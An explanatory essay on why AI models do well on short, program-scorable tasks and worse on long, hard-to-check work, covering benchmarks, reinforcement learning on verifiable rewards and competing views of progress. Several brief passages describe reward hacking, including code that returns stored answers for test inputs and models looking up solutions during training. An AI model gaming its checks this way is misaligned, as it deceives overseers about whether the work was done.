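# Why AI systems do well on short, scorable tasks and worse on long work that is hard to measure

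## Which tasks AI systems do well and which they do badly

Large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models, are AI systems trained on very large collections of text and then adapted to answer questions, write software and carry out work on a computer. In 2025 and 2026 such systems solved hard problems in mathematics and rebuilt large programs, but they did much worse on long projects whose quality people had to judge. Researchers disagree about why. The answer affects how much to trust forecasts of AI progress, because most published measurements come from work that a program can score.

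In *MirrorCode*, a test by the AI research group Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, a model must rebuild 25 programs without access to their source code. Automatic tests then compare each copy's output with the original's. One of the programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI help would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours, at a cost of $251, and the best copies passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. The original code was probably in the model's training data, which may have helped. Every model still failed on the most complex programs, The Decoder reported in *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*.

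A person has to judge the results of freelance work. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Together they represent over 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours each, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page. Evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's and decide whether a client would accept the AI's work, as the Center for AI Safety explains in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. When the index began, the best system produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 later raised the record to 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

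### Five properties behind "short and scorable"

People often say that AI does well on short, scorable tasks. This description combines five properties that can vary separately: how long the task is, how easy the result is to check, how much similar material is in the training data, how clear the goal is, and how much the task requires new ideas.

A long-horizon task takes a skilled person many hours, days or longer, with later steps depending on earlier ones. Rebuilding gotree is a long-horizon task. It is also checkable (many writers say "verifiable"), meaning that someone can score the result quickly, cheaply and reliably, usually with a program. A task is hard to check if its result is slow, expensive or contested to score, or if its goal is itself unclear. Some hard-to-check tasks are very short. For example, a researcher can decide in ten minutes which experiment to run next and then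 wait months to learn whether it was a good choice. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios*, an essay on measuring AI ability, compares a clean problem and a fuzzy one that each take a person two hours. It gives reasons to doubt that a model would succeed equally often on both, as it would if only length mattered.

When a task is easy to check, the company can use the score in training, and the model can check its own work as it goes. On a software project, for example, the model can write a test suite, run it, fix what fails and repeat. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, attributes much of the success on large software projects to this loop, because the next round of tests catches most mistakes. On some tasks, the company can easily score the result but the model cannot check itself as it works. Redwood Research's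 impression is that models do much worse on these tasks than on tasks where they can check themselves, and that the further drop is much smaller when the company cannot easily score the result either.

A checker, such as a test suite, makes repeated attempts useful because it can immediately pick out one that succeeded. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 5% and k at 50, that is about 92%. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) points out that without a checker, a majority vote among the attempts stops helping, because the model cannot distinguish a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.

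A task with a clear goal can still be laborious to check. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes the projects in the Remote Labor Index as well-defined and relatively self-contained. Yet Scale Labs, which developed the index with the Center for AI Safety, needs three evaluators for each project. It reports 94.4% agreement using their majority vote, so the verdicts take a lot of work to reach even though they are not especially contested.

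MirrorCode also varies the amount of relevant training data while keeping the goal and the tests the same. For its leaderboard, models generally rebuild each program in both Go, a mainstream programming language, and Ada, for which much less code exists. Unlike Ada code, personal essays are plentiful in any collection of web text, but there is no agreed way to score them.

The need for new ideas can also hold a model back even when its results are easy to measure. Redwood Research describes trials with a scaffold, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and helper agents. On two large software projects, the AI did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On an AI research problem that people had already optimised well, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, mostly by tweaking, because it was not very good at finding ideas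 or choosing among them. The trials were informal and the tasks undisclosed, so the results illustrate the distinction but don't measure it precisely. A comment on the Alignment Forum copy of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* suggests that such software projects are also easy to split among many helpers who know little about the whole.

In ordinary work, longer tasks tend to be harder to measure. *Benchmarking real work*, a proposal for testing AI on engineers' daily tasks, assumes that long software work contains a larger share of hard-to-check tasks. Overcoming Bias' *Easy To Hard Discipline Academic Careers Paths* describes a similar pattern in companies, where higher-level decisions matter more and are harder to judge. Companies usually respond by testing people on easy-to-judge work first.

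### How developers train the models

Developers first pretrain a model to predict a very large body of existing text and other data, one small piece at a time. The right answer is whatever came next in the original, so nobody has to grade the predictions. The model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and styles of argument this way. But pretraining rewards matching existing text even when that text is mediocre, so a model that accurately predicts what a mediocre consultant would write next produces mediocre advice.

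Training on human preferences then steers the model towards answers that people want. Raters compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers train a separate reward model to predict those choices, and adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the textbook by CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, lists it as one way to supply a training signal for fuzzy tasks. In a newer variant, developers replace the overall preference with a rubric. They break quality into explicit criteria, a language model judges the answer on each one, and a program combines the verdicts into a single score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes this variant's drawback, a strong dependence on the quality of the judge.

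In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, often abbreviated RLVR (for "verifiable rewards"), the model attempts a task, a program rather than a rater scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The program can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known one, as in the example in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), or run tests on code. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei says that being able to check solutions is equivalent to being able to build a training environment, and that people have managed to optimise virtually anything they can measure. Any fault in the measure carries over into the training. Reward hacking means raising the score without doing what the score was designed to measure, for instance by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers.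 Epoch AI keeps some MirrorCode tests hidden from the models to prevent this.

### Benchmarks and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. *Good Benchmarks* (2026), a guide to writing such tasks, says that the checking program must almost never accept a wrong solution or reject a right one, and that two experts who each wrote a checker from the task description should end up accepting the same solutions. "Make this game more fun" fails because the grading would be subjective. METR, an organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, acknowledges in *Research update towards reconciling slowdown with time horizons* (2025) that automatic scoring is practical because the tests run quickly and work for every new model. The same update warns that such scores may overestimate performance in real use.

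Benchmark scores are also hard to compare across years, because models' scores level off near the maximum and researchers move on to harder questions. On MMLU, a test across many academic subjects, the best model scored 43.9% in 2020, and leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024 (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

METR introduced a different scale, the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes, and the model may finish much sooner. To estimate the horizon, METR pays programmers to do a range of tasks, records how long they take, and runs the model on the same tasks. In Lee's summary, GPT-4 (March 2023) had a horizon of 4 minutes, GPT-5 (August 2025) had one of 3 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) had one of 12 hours.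 The last estimate had an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR with little evidence for an upper limit.

A 12-hour time horizon on benchmark tasks does not imply a 12-hour horizon on a job, because real tasks connect to other tasks, involve other people and have goals that change midway. *Benchmarking real work* also argues that benchmarks seldom include hard-to-check tasks because grading them takes too long. If grading one attempt takes a person 5% of the time needed to do the task, grading twenty attempts takes as long as doing the task once, and researchers want to run a benchmark many times. The resulting time horizons are therefore probably too optimistic about long work in general.

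### Kinds of hard-to-check task

Hard-to-check tasks have little in common except that they can't be scored quickly, cheaply and reliably. Most fall into one or more of four categories.

Some tasks are hard to check only because checking is expensive. Engineers have to pay for large experiments to learn whether a change improves a full-scale AI training run. In healthcare, *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) identifies expensive grading, by experts or by large AI judges, as the bottleneck. A company with a large budget may therefore be able to train on these tasks long before it can train on the other kinds.

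The results of other tasks take a long time to appear. A forecast can't be checked until the outcome is known, and software that works at first may break half a year later. One engineer, replying to *Benchmarking real work*, wanted to know whether a code change would get them paged at two in the morning, which no test on the day of the change can settle. By the time the result is known, much else has changed, so it is hard to tell what the original work contributed.

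Some tasks require judgment that no test can check, such as choosing which idea to pursue or predicting which design will last. Writers on AI often call this judgment "taste". Competent people may disagree about such choices even after they see the outcome. Redwood Research finds that current systems have quite bad taste in many fields, and thinks their taste is improving substantially more slowly than their ability to carry out tasks in general. This is an impression from heavy use of the systems, not a measured result.

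Finally, the goal may be unclear. When a parent wants help planning a child's summer, much of the work is finding out what would count as a good plan. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* distinguishes tasks that become checkable once someone supplies the missing context from tasks that remain uncheckable even then. The summer plan has elements of both, since camp dates can be checked but people can disagree about what makes a summer good.

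Research papers differ in what they call hard to verify. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), for example, uses "hard-to-verify" for mathematical answers that have a correct form but take some reasoning to check against it. Many of these would count as checkable by the definitions above.

### How little anyone has described of what people do at work

Nobody knows what share of work falls under each kind, partly because nobody has a good description of the work. In the first half of 2025, Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* argued that forecasters were predicting AI that could do everything people do, but no one in the field had set out what that was. The essay began to describe that work through examples. Planning a child's summer means consulting family and friends, following up when they don't answer, and tracking hundreds of constraints.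 Someone who builds a business must pick an idea, decide when to abandon it, hire people and avoid fraud. A support specialist learns the product on the job and has to know when to ask for help.

The experts consulted for the essay thought learning and memory were among the biggest barriers. These were opinions given in a discussion, and models have changed a great deal since. A mathematician who commented on the essay also objected to its opening quip that AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis (a famous open conjecture) before it could plan a weekend in Boston. The mathematician argued that any human who proved the conjecture would show judgment, memory and insight, and that research differs from an exam question whose author already has a solution in mind.

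Two later projects studied AI automation task by task. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) found the descriptions in the standard US database of jobs too broad for tracking AI research. One listed task for computer scientists is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI wrote its own list of over sixty tasks in AI research and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 5, how far AI automates each. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) looked at the whole labour market. They derived more than 6,000 tasks from the same US database and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. They included only text-based tasks that a language model can attempt, which leaves out much of the work the Second Thoughts essay discusses.

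### Three views and four questions

One view is that AI systems improve fastest on tasks a program can score because developers can most easily reward those tasks in training. Another is that the systems have absorbed existing results but lack whatever in a mind produces new concepts and methods. A third is that they are also improving at hard-to-check work, only later, and that pass-or-fail grading hides the progress. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* illustrates this last possibility with one research task and twelve models.

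Four questions divide these views:

- Is the obstacle the length of a task or the difficulty of checking it?
- How well do the systems do, and how fast do they improve, when people judge the finished work?
- Is there transfer, that is, does training on checkable tasks also improve performance on work that is hard to check?
- What evidence would show understanding, as opposed to good scores?

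## The view that the training signal explains the difference

On this view, AI systems are best at mathematics and programming because developers can score those tasks automatically and so can reward good attempts millions of times. When work is slow or expensive to score, developers reward far fewer attempts, and less accurately. If that is the whole explanation, a system should become good at almost any task once someone builds a reliable way to score it.

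Wei gives the view its best-known form, which he calls "verifier's law". The ease of training an AI to solve a task, he writes, "is proportional to how verifiable the task is". He adds a prediction: AI will solve every task that is "possible to solve and easy to verify". A task suits training, in his account, to the extent that it has five properties:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
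- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- The result of the check closely follows the real quality of the solution.
- The check ranks solutions from better to worse, and doesn't only separate right from wrong.

The problem of fitting eleven equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger hexagon has all five properties. Everyone agrees that smaller is better, a program can measure many arrangements at once without error, and the arrangements can be ranked by the size of the outer hexagon. AlphaEvolve, a Google system, searches for better solutions to problems like this one by guess-and-check. A solution to a single open problem can be valuable by itself, so AlphaEvolve's success on one problem doesn't have to help with any other.

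Wei expects the law to hold mainly because a neural network learns most when a developer can adjust it many times and each adjustment carries a lot of information. He thinks speed of iteration also explains why digital technology has advanced much faster than physical technology.

Many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but a layperson can quickly see whether the site works. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much effort to check as to do. Some claims take far longer to check than to make. Testing whether a diet of bison and broccoli is good for people in general, for example, would take years.

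The site in the Instagram example is easy to check only if "working" means what a visitor sees. A visitor can tell that the pages load, but not whether the code is secure or whether engineers will be able to change it next year.

How easy a task is to check depends partly on whether someone has prepared a way to check it in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of test cases lets people find out whether a program is correct without reading it line by line.

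### How one training step works

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a widely used method of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The model makes a group of attempts at the same question, and a program scores each one. The method then compares each attempt with the rest of its group by computing an "advantage":

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

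Training makes the text of an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. An advantage further from zero produces a larger change, within limits that stop the model from shifting too far in one step.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a task, each scored 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. If one attempt passes, the group mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The passing attempt has an advantage of 0.875 ÷ 0.331, about +2.65, and each failure has an advantage of −0.125 ÷ 0.331, about −0.38. If four of the eight pass, the advantages are +1 and −1, so the method rewards a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all eight fail, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the attempts. The same happens if all eight pass.

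For a task on which the model succeeds with probability p, and a group of G independent attempts, the chance of a group with no signal is p^G + (1 − p)^G. At a 1% success rate, about 92% of groups of eight teach nothing. Larger groups help, up to a point:

| Success rate on the task | Groups of 8 with no signal | Groups of 64 with no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
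| 50% | 1% | about 0% |

Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* by training a small model on school mathematics questions, with a group of four answers to each question. In one run, 69% of 800 groups gave no signal because the answers were all wrong (about 55%) or all right (about 14%). The share was so high because the model almost always solved some questions and almost never solved others.

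Part of the loss comes from the formula and is avoidable. When Nie and colleagues doubled the group size to eight, the model's final accuracy rose from 28% to 82%. When they kept groups of four but gave every pass +1 and every failure −1, whatever the rest of the group did, accuracy reached 74%. Under that rule, a group of failures does change the model by making the failed attempts less likely, although the group still contains no success to reinforce.

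Success rates just above zero are also a problem, because the update then depends on the one or two attempts that happened to succeed. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) notes that the signal-to-noise ratio is lowest at such rates. Developers choose their tasks accordingly. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at the startups that supply them with training tasks. Several wanted the model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested including some tasks that the model always fails, because it may learn to pass them later in training. Once the model passes a task about 70% of the time, a developer may replace that task with a harder one.

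Training a model on tasks that a program can score can produce large gains on such tasks. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero this way, starting from a pretrained model and using only scorable tasks. The training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million scored attempts. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are numbers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but it remained limited at writing and at answering open-ended questions. OpenAI's o1, an earlier model trained in a similar way, also improved most in domains with checkable answers, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*.

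### What long attempts cost

A score usually arrives only at the end of an attempt, so longer tasks produce fewer scores for the same amount of computing. In a million hours of running time, an AI agent can make a million attempts at a one-hour task, but only a thousand at a thousand-hour task. If training compares attempts in groups of eight, that makes 125,000 groups for the short task and 125 for the long one. The model can learn from a group that contains both passes and failures. If it succeeds 1% of the time on both tasks, there will be about 9,700 such groups for the short task and about 10 for the long one.

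The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) makes the same point with information theory. Models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, each token gives the model at most about 16 bits of information at the start and perhaps 3 bits later, when the model can predict most of the text. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, however long the attempt. At the time, attempts at hard reasoning problems ran to more than 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the essay's guess is a million tokens per attempt, which would give the model less than a millionth of a bit per token.

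A pass-or-fail result provides at most one bit of information, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a 1% success rate, the average is about 0.08 bits, because the result is nearly always the expected failure.

These numbers are only upper limits on what a model could learn. The essay acknowledges that a bit about whether a plan worked may be worth more than many bits about the wording of a hasty internet comment. Scores for partial success could also carry more than one bit. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies to a related argument that more reinforcement learning brings poor returns. It notes that there is little public data and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and its successor o3.

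Still, researchers do keep agents' attempts short during training. *Maco-RL* (2026) stops attempts at software tasks after an hour. Once 80% of a group has finished, it also ends any attempt that has run for 40 minutes, so that a few slow ones don't hold up the rest. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) allows 60 turns per attempt in training and 150 in the final test, because training involves several attempts at every task. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains agents to do research with search tools, starts with a small allowance of tool calls and raises it as the model improves. When the researchers gave the model the full allowance from the start, it often lost the right direction early and spent the remaining turns on useless actions.

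*KLong* (2026) calls it infeasible to train from beginning to end on tasks that can take more than 12 hours. Its method instead raises the time limit in stages, and another AI model grades the unfinished work against a detailed rubric.

Some methods reduce the work needed to train on longer tasks. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) trained an agent on 90 tasks in a simulated set of apps and found that scoring only the final outcome was enough. Training took 259,200 attempts and about 2,690 hours of processor time. The attempts averaged only about 43 turns and 37 seconds of processor time each, so the result is only weak evidence about projects that take days. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (2026) scores the parts of a task separately and lets the model retry from the point where it went wrong. This made each training step take between 1.6 and 2.4 times as long on short tasks,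 but made it 11% faster on a longer task of about 33 turns, because the model repeated only the last part of each attempt. Both methods still require a way to score either the outcome or the parts of the task.

The training-signal view can therefore use one mechanism to explain why systems do well on tasks that are both short and scorable. A developer can collect fewer scores on long tasks with the same resources, and each score is less useful when the work is hard to check. But this doesn't mean that a model must train on attempts as long as the work it will later do. Claude Opus 4.7 worked for 14 hours to rebuild gotree. Anthropic may have trained it on attempts of that length, or the model may have learned from shorter ones how to keep going.

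### Where tasks and checks already exist

A developer needs tasks, answers and usually an environment (the files, programs or simulated websites in which the model acts) before it can run any attempts. For some subjects, people had already made all of these for other reasons.

DeepSeek's training data shows which kinds of problems were easy to obtain. The data included 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 coding questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. The mathematics questions came from exams and competitions, which have answer keys. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check. It collected more than 7,600 programming problems from two competition websites, but the sites don't publish their test cases, so it had a model write new ones. It kept the tests that correct programs passed and that exposed faults in incorrect programs.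 The bug-fixing tasks came from public code repositories, where programmers had recorded a description of the fault, the faulty code and the tests that a repair must pass as part of their ordinary work.

Few other professions leave such complete records. An architect's office may keep the final drawings, but it has no program that can test whether a different design would have been as good.

The same paper describes how slow or unreliable checks limited DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. Tests on large software projects took so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on them, and the model improved little over its predecessor on software engineering. For writing, DeepSeek couldn't build a dependable score. It trained a reward model on pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared, and used it only in the last 400 steps of a 1,700-step stage. The paper warns that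 more steps could lead to reward hacking, in which the model exploits faults in the score. By comparison, R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on scores from programs.

More than 35 new firms build tasks and environments that don't already exist, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. Some charge about $20,000 to copy a website such as DoorDash so that a model can practise using it. OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. A good copy of a complicated product like Slack can cost around $300,000, according to one of Barber and Denain's interviewees. The tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000 each. At those prices, commissioning DeepSeek's roughly 80,000 reasoning questions would have cost between $16 million and $160 million.

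The computing costs money too. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that 64 attempts at a task, at 500,000 tokens each, cost $480, or $2,400 if a developer uses the task in five training runs. It concludes that developers should pay for good tasks, because a bad one wastes the money spent on computing. Mechanize sells such tasks, and it takes the figure of 64 attempts from DeepSeek-R1, whose paper reports 16. With 16 attempts the cost per run would be $120, but a bad task would still waste it.

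Faulty tasks are common. One researcher complained to Barber and Denain about the many buggy website copies on the market, and most of the people they interviewed judged a task's quality mainly by how well it resists reward hacking. Models have looked up solutions, or found them in later versions of the code that the task's author failed to remove. Another researcher pointed out that many programs can pass the same tests although some are better designed. Training based only on the tests does not reward the better design.

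This history fits the order in which abilities appeared. Mathematics and coding came first because their tasks were the most plentiful. Office work in spreadsheets and customer databases is now a growing market because its results are valuable and fairly easy to measure. Several of the suppliers' customers want longer tasks next. If the training-signal view is right, performance in each area should improve noticeably soon after good environments for it become available.

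### Checking while the work is under way

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood Research post on large software tasks, says an easy check helps more than he had thought, because it is useful both in training and while the model is working. He ranks first the tasks that both the developer and the model can check, then those that only the developer can score, and last those that neither can easily check. A forecast of a past event belongs in the middle group if the developer knows the outcome and the model doesn't.

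Suppose a project has 100 steps, a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and a single uncorrected error ruins the project. If the model doesn't check its work as it goes, its chance of success is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

Now suppose that a test after each step catches 90% of errors and never raises a false alarm, and that the model retries until the test finds nothing wrong. Each try has a 95% chance of being correct, a 0.5% chance of containing an error that the test misses, and a 4.5% chance of containing an error that the test catches, which leads to another try. The chance of finishing a step correctly is therefore 0.95 ÷ 0.955, or about 99.5%. Over 100 steps, that gives a 59% chance of success, and the model needs only about 105 tries on average.

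A check that works only at the end of the project is much less useful, because the model would need about 117 complete attempts, or 11,700 steps, for an even chance that one succeeds. If a test of each step catches only half of the errors, success falls from 59% to about 7%. False alarms do less damage in this simple calculation. Rejecting a tenth of correct steps lowers success only from 59% to 56%, although the model has to do more work.

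Checking may work less well on real projects than in this example. A model that misinterprets a requirement may make the same mistake on every retry and repeat it in the tests it writes. Greenblatt's remedies include having several AIs write tests and improving the tests as the work proceeds. He also notes that some software is hard to build through small corrections, such as programs that run on many machines at once or depend on difficult algorithms.

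In Greenblatt's experience, models lose more from being unable to check their own work than from lacking an easy score in training. This is some evidence against the view that training explains the gap. If training scores were the main cause, models should forecast nearly as well as they write software, because developers can train them on forecasts of past events about as easily as on software. If Greenblatt's impression is correct, much of the models' success with software comes from running tests as they work. A model might then do well on a new type of task as soon as it had a good test to run, even without further training.

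Training may still account for the slower improvement in judgment. Greenblatt suggests that models acquire judgment in a field mostly from pretraining or from reinforcement learning in that field, and that judgment doesn't currently carry over well between fields. He guesses that pretraining advances two or three times more slowly than AI as a whole. In fields where developers do little reinforcement learning, judgment would then improve at that slower rate.

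### Dario Amodei's doubt

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is among the most confident forecasters of rapid AI progress. In 2026 he told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he was 90% sure of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Apart from disasters such as a war over Taiwan, his one fundamental doubt was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery as basic as the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. He called the doubt small and said he was almost certain there is a reliable path to such tasks.

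Patel objected that people become good at both kinds of work, so an emphasis on verification suggests that the models don't really generalise. Amodei replied that models already generalise substantially from checkable tasks to others, which was why he was confident. He compared the present with the early days of pretraining, when models trained only on a narrow collection of text did poorly on other text, and broad ability appeared once developers trained on a wide sample of the internet. As developers add more types of task, he expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course. He thinks that if he is wrong, AI will do all the checkable work and part of the rest.

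Amodei runs a company whose value depends on this forecast, and he gave no measurements of how much carries over. His admission is stronger evidence than his confidence because it goes against his company's interest and identifies the same weak point as Wei's law. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, adds that the class of checkable tasks is larger than it looks if one counts the parts of a task separately. A Mars mission, for example, includes thousands of calculations and components that engineers can test, although someone still has to decide whether the parts add up to a good plan.

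### How much of a law it is

Verifier's law is worded as a proportionality, but Wei gives no scale for the ease of training. He also doesn't say how to combine his five properties into a measure of verifiability, so the law can't rank a task with an exact check that takes a week against a task with an unreliable check that takes a second. The law is better understood as a tendency for better checks to make training easier, other things being equal.

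A model can learn one task much more easily than another even when both can be checked perfectly. With groups of 64 attempts, a model that succeeds half the time learns from practically every group, while a model that succeeds once in ten thousand attempts learns from fewer than 1% of them. The starting success rate depends on what the model already knows, which comes largely from pretraining. Pretraining also gave models much of their fluency in essays and conversation, which no program can score reliably. The law therefore mainly describes what reinforcement learning can add.

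Wei's evidence is weaker than it first appears. He points out that most benchmarks of the past ten years are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. Researchers therefore have few comparable results on tasks that lack these properties, and they can't tell from the success rate on popular benchmarks how much the properties matter. Mathematics and programming also have clear goals, a lot of existing text and close attention from developers, any of which could explain some of the progress.

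Progress in software engineering is a partial test of this view. In early 2025, DeepSeek attributed its model's small gains in this area to slow checks and expected to fix the problem. Suppliers have since built many coding environments, and models now complete software projects that would take a person weeks, as the view predicts. But developers also improved pretraining and the scaffolds around the models over the same period, which could explain some of the gains. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a model on the same type of hard-to-check work for equally long, one with a reliable score and the other with an unreliable one.

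The law's prediction depends heavily on the condition that a task be "possible to solve". If a checkable problem remains open for decades, a defender can always say that it had no solution or that AI needs more time. The condition causes no difficulty for tasks that people have already done. MirrorCode's most complex programs exist, so writing them is possible, and automatic tests can check a copy, but every model has failed on them so far. Wei expects AI to solve such problems within a few years. If models still fail after that, despite heavy training on similar tasks, the prediction will have been wrong.

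Even with a reliable way to check solutions to an unsolved problem, a model still has to produce the first one. A perfect test for proofs of the Riemann hypothesis would be useless for training a model whose attempts never contained a proof or any part that the test could reward. The experiment by Nie and colleagues shows this limit on a small scale. Their best method raised the model's success rate on a single attempt by 11.9 percentage points, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts by only 2.2 points. The model had mostly become more likely to produce solutions it could already find. The model was small and the training short, so longer training on harder problems might do more to widen the range of problems a model can solve.

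## The view that the systems lack the source of understanding

Better scoring helps only if a model sometimes produces something worth rewarding. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about the risk that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks current systems have absorbed a vast number of human results but have very little of what produced them. He calls the missing part "generators of understanding", meaning whatever in a mind produces new concepts and methods. He described this view in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023; AGI is artificial general intelligence) and defended it in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written dialogue with AI safety researcher Abram Demski, who expects larger models and new training methods to keep bringing rapid progress.

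### Many ideas and a long search

Benson-Tilsen starts by claiming that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, meaning general ideas about how to learn and think. His examples include search, probability distributions, recombination and gradient descent (adjusting a neural network in many small steps that reduce its errors). He argues that a computer doesn't contain the right combination of these ideas by default. A program won't become intelligent just because nobody can name an obstacle, any more than steel will form a bridge because nothing prevents it.

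Evolution found the ideas behind human minds by varying brains in many ways at once over a very long time, with feedback on whole lives. Suppose a genetic change slightly alters how a child's brain develops, and twenty years later the adult has more children as a result. Evolution favours the change whether it affects thoughts that last half a second or projects that last five years. AI developers, by contrast, get most of their feedback from brief tasks and try out new methods in small training runs before they pay for large ones. Benson-Tilsen therefore expects AI systems to be lopsided, with great ability wherever feedback comes quickly.

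Benson-Tilsen thinks people have found few of the necessary ideas so far, and not very impressive ones. In his view, most researchers never have such an idea, a lucky one has one, and only the rare genius has several. He thinks AI that speeds up ordinary research would help less than it seems to, because giving researchers more time doesn't produce proportionally more deep ideas. He also rejects a common reading of the "bitter lesson", AI researcher Richard Sutton's observation that general methods which exploit more computing power beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. Benson-Tilsen thinks someone still has to invent the general methods.

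Current systems perform many tasks well, but he considers this weak evidence that they contain the necessary ideas, because they could perform those tasks without those ideas. Most of the dialogue is about this last step of the argument.

Demski agreed that a strong mind needs ideas but expected them to be much easier to find. He objected that the argument about steel would also have shown that bridges were far in the future, even while engineers were trying to build one. Benson-Tilsen accepted that people's efforts make success far more likely. But he would want to see a working demonstration of the core parts before predicting success within a few years, and he doesn't think current models are such a demonstration.

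A commenter on the dialogue questioned the role of evolution. If people acquire most of their abilities during their lifetimes, evolution may have had to find only a good way of learning, which might not take many ideas. Neither side can tell how many ideas are needed. In 2023, Benson-Tilsen put the median date for AGI at around 2075 but admitted that he had almost no idea how much more understanding it would take. His argument is therefore stronger as a reason to doubt confident predictions of a near date than as a reason to believe the date is far away.

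### Having an idea and copying one

According to Benson-Tilsen, a person has an idea "originarily" if it arises in that person's own thinking, and non-originarily if, for example, the person copies it from someone else. A student who works out a known theorem without having seen it has the idea originarily, so an originary idea doesn't have to be new to the world. Every new idea is originary, though, because there was nobody to copy it from.

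Benson-Tilsen's main example is a child's concept of a chair. Children learn to think about chairs largely on their own, rather than mainly by copying adults, and afterwards connect the concept to the word "chair". He grants that words also help people think. A language model instead starts with the word and an enormous number of sentences in which people who already had the concept used it.

The difference matters most when a concept doesn't fit a new case. Someone who meets a beanbag for the first time can ask whether it is a chair, notice that it does some of what a chair does, and adjust their idea of a chair. Benson-Tilsen believes a language model's concepts are fixed and partial. The model can combine them in new ways and draw conclusions from them, but it can't rework them to suit an unfamiliar setting nearly as well as a person can. He thinks this would remain true even if a company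 kept training the model by current methods.

This is a claim about degree. Demski described the models as having mostly "crystallised" intelligence, meaning stored knowledge and skill, and a little "fluid" intelligence, the ability to handle the unfamiliar. He assumed that Benson-Tilsen thought they had no fluid intelligence. Benson-Tilsen corrected him, saying that a trained model has a tiny but nonzero amount and that the whole setup that trains it has somewhat more.

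Another commenter pointed out that very few people extend human knowledge, so it may be unfair to expect it of AI. A society might have to raise a billion people to get the one who advances a particular field, whereas AI developers can make many attempts and need only one success. Benson-Tilsen answered that nearly all children build their own concepts, even though earlier generations have already found the easy ones. Great scientists differ from other people in health, inclination and circumstances, but everyone shares the basic mechanism. Extra attempts help much less if that mechanism is absent. He noted that a laptop running a random program every five minutes would eventually produce a general intelligence, but that fact is almost no help in predicting when.

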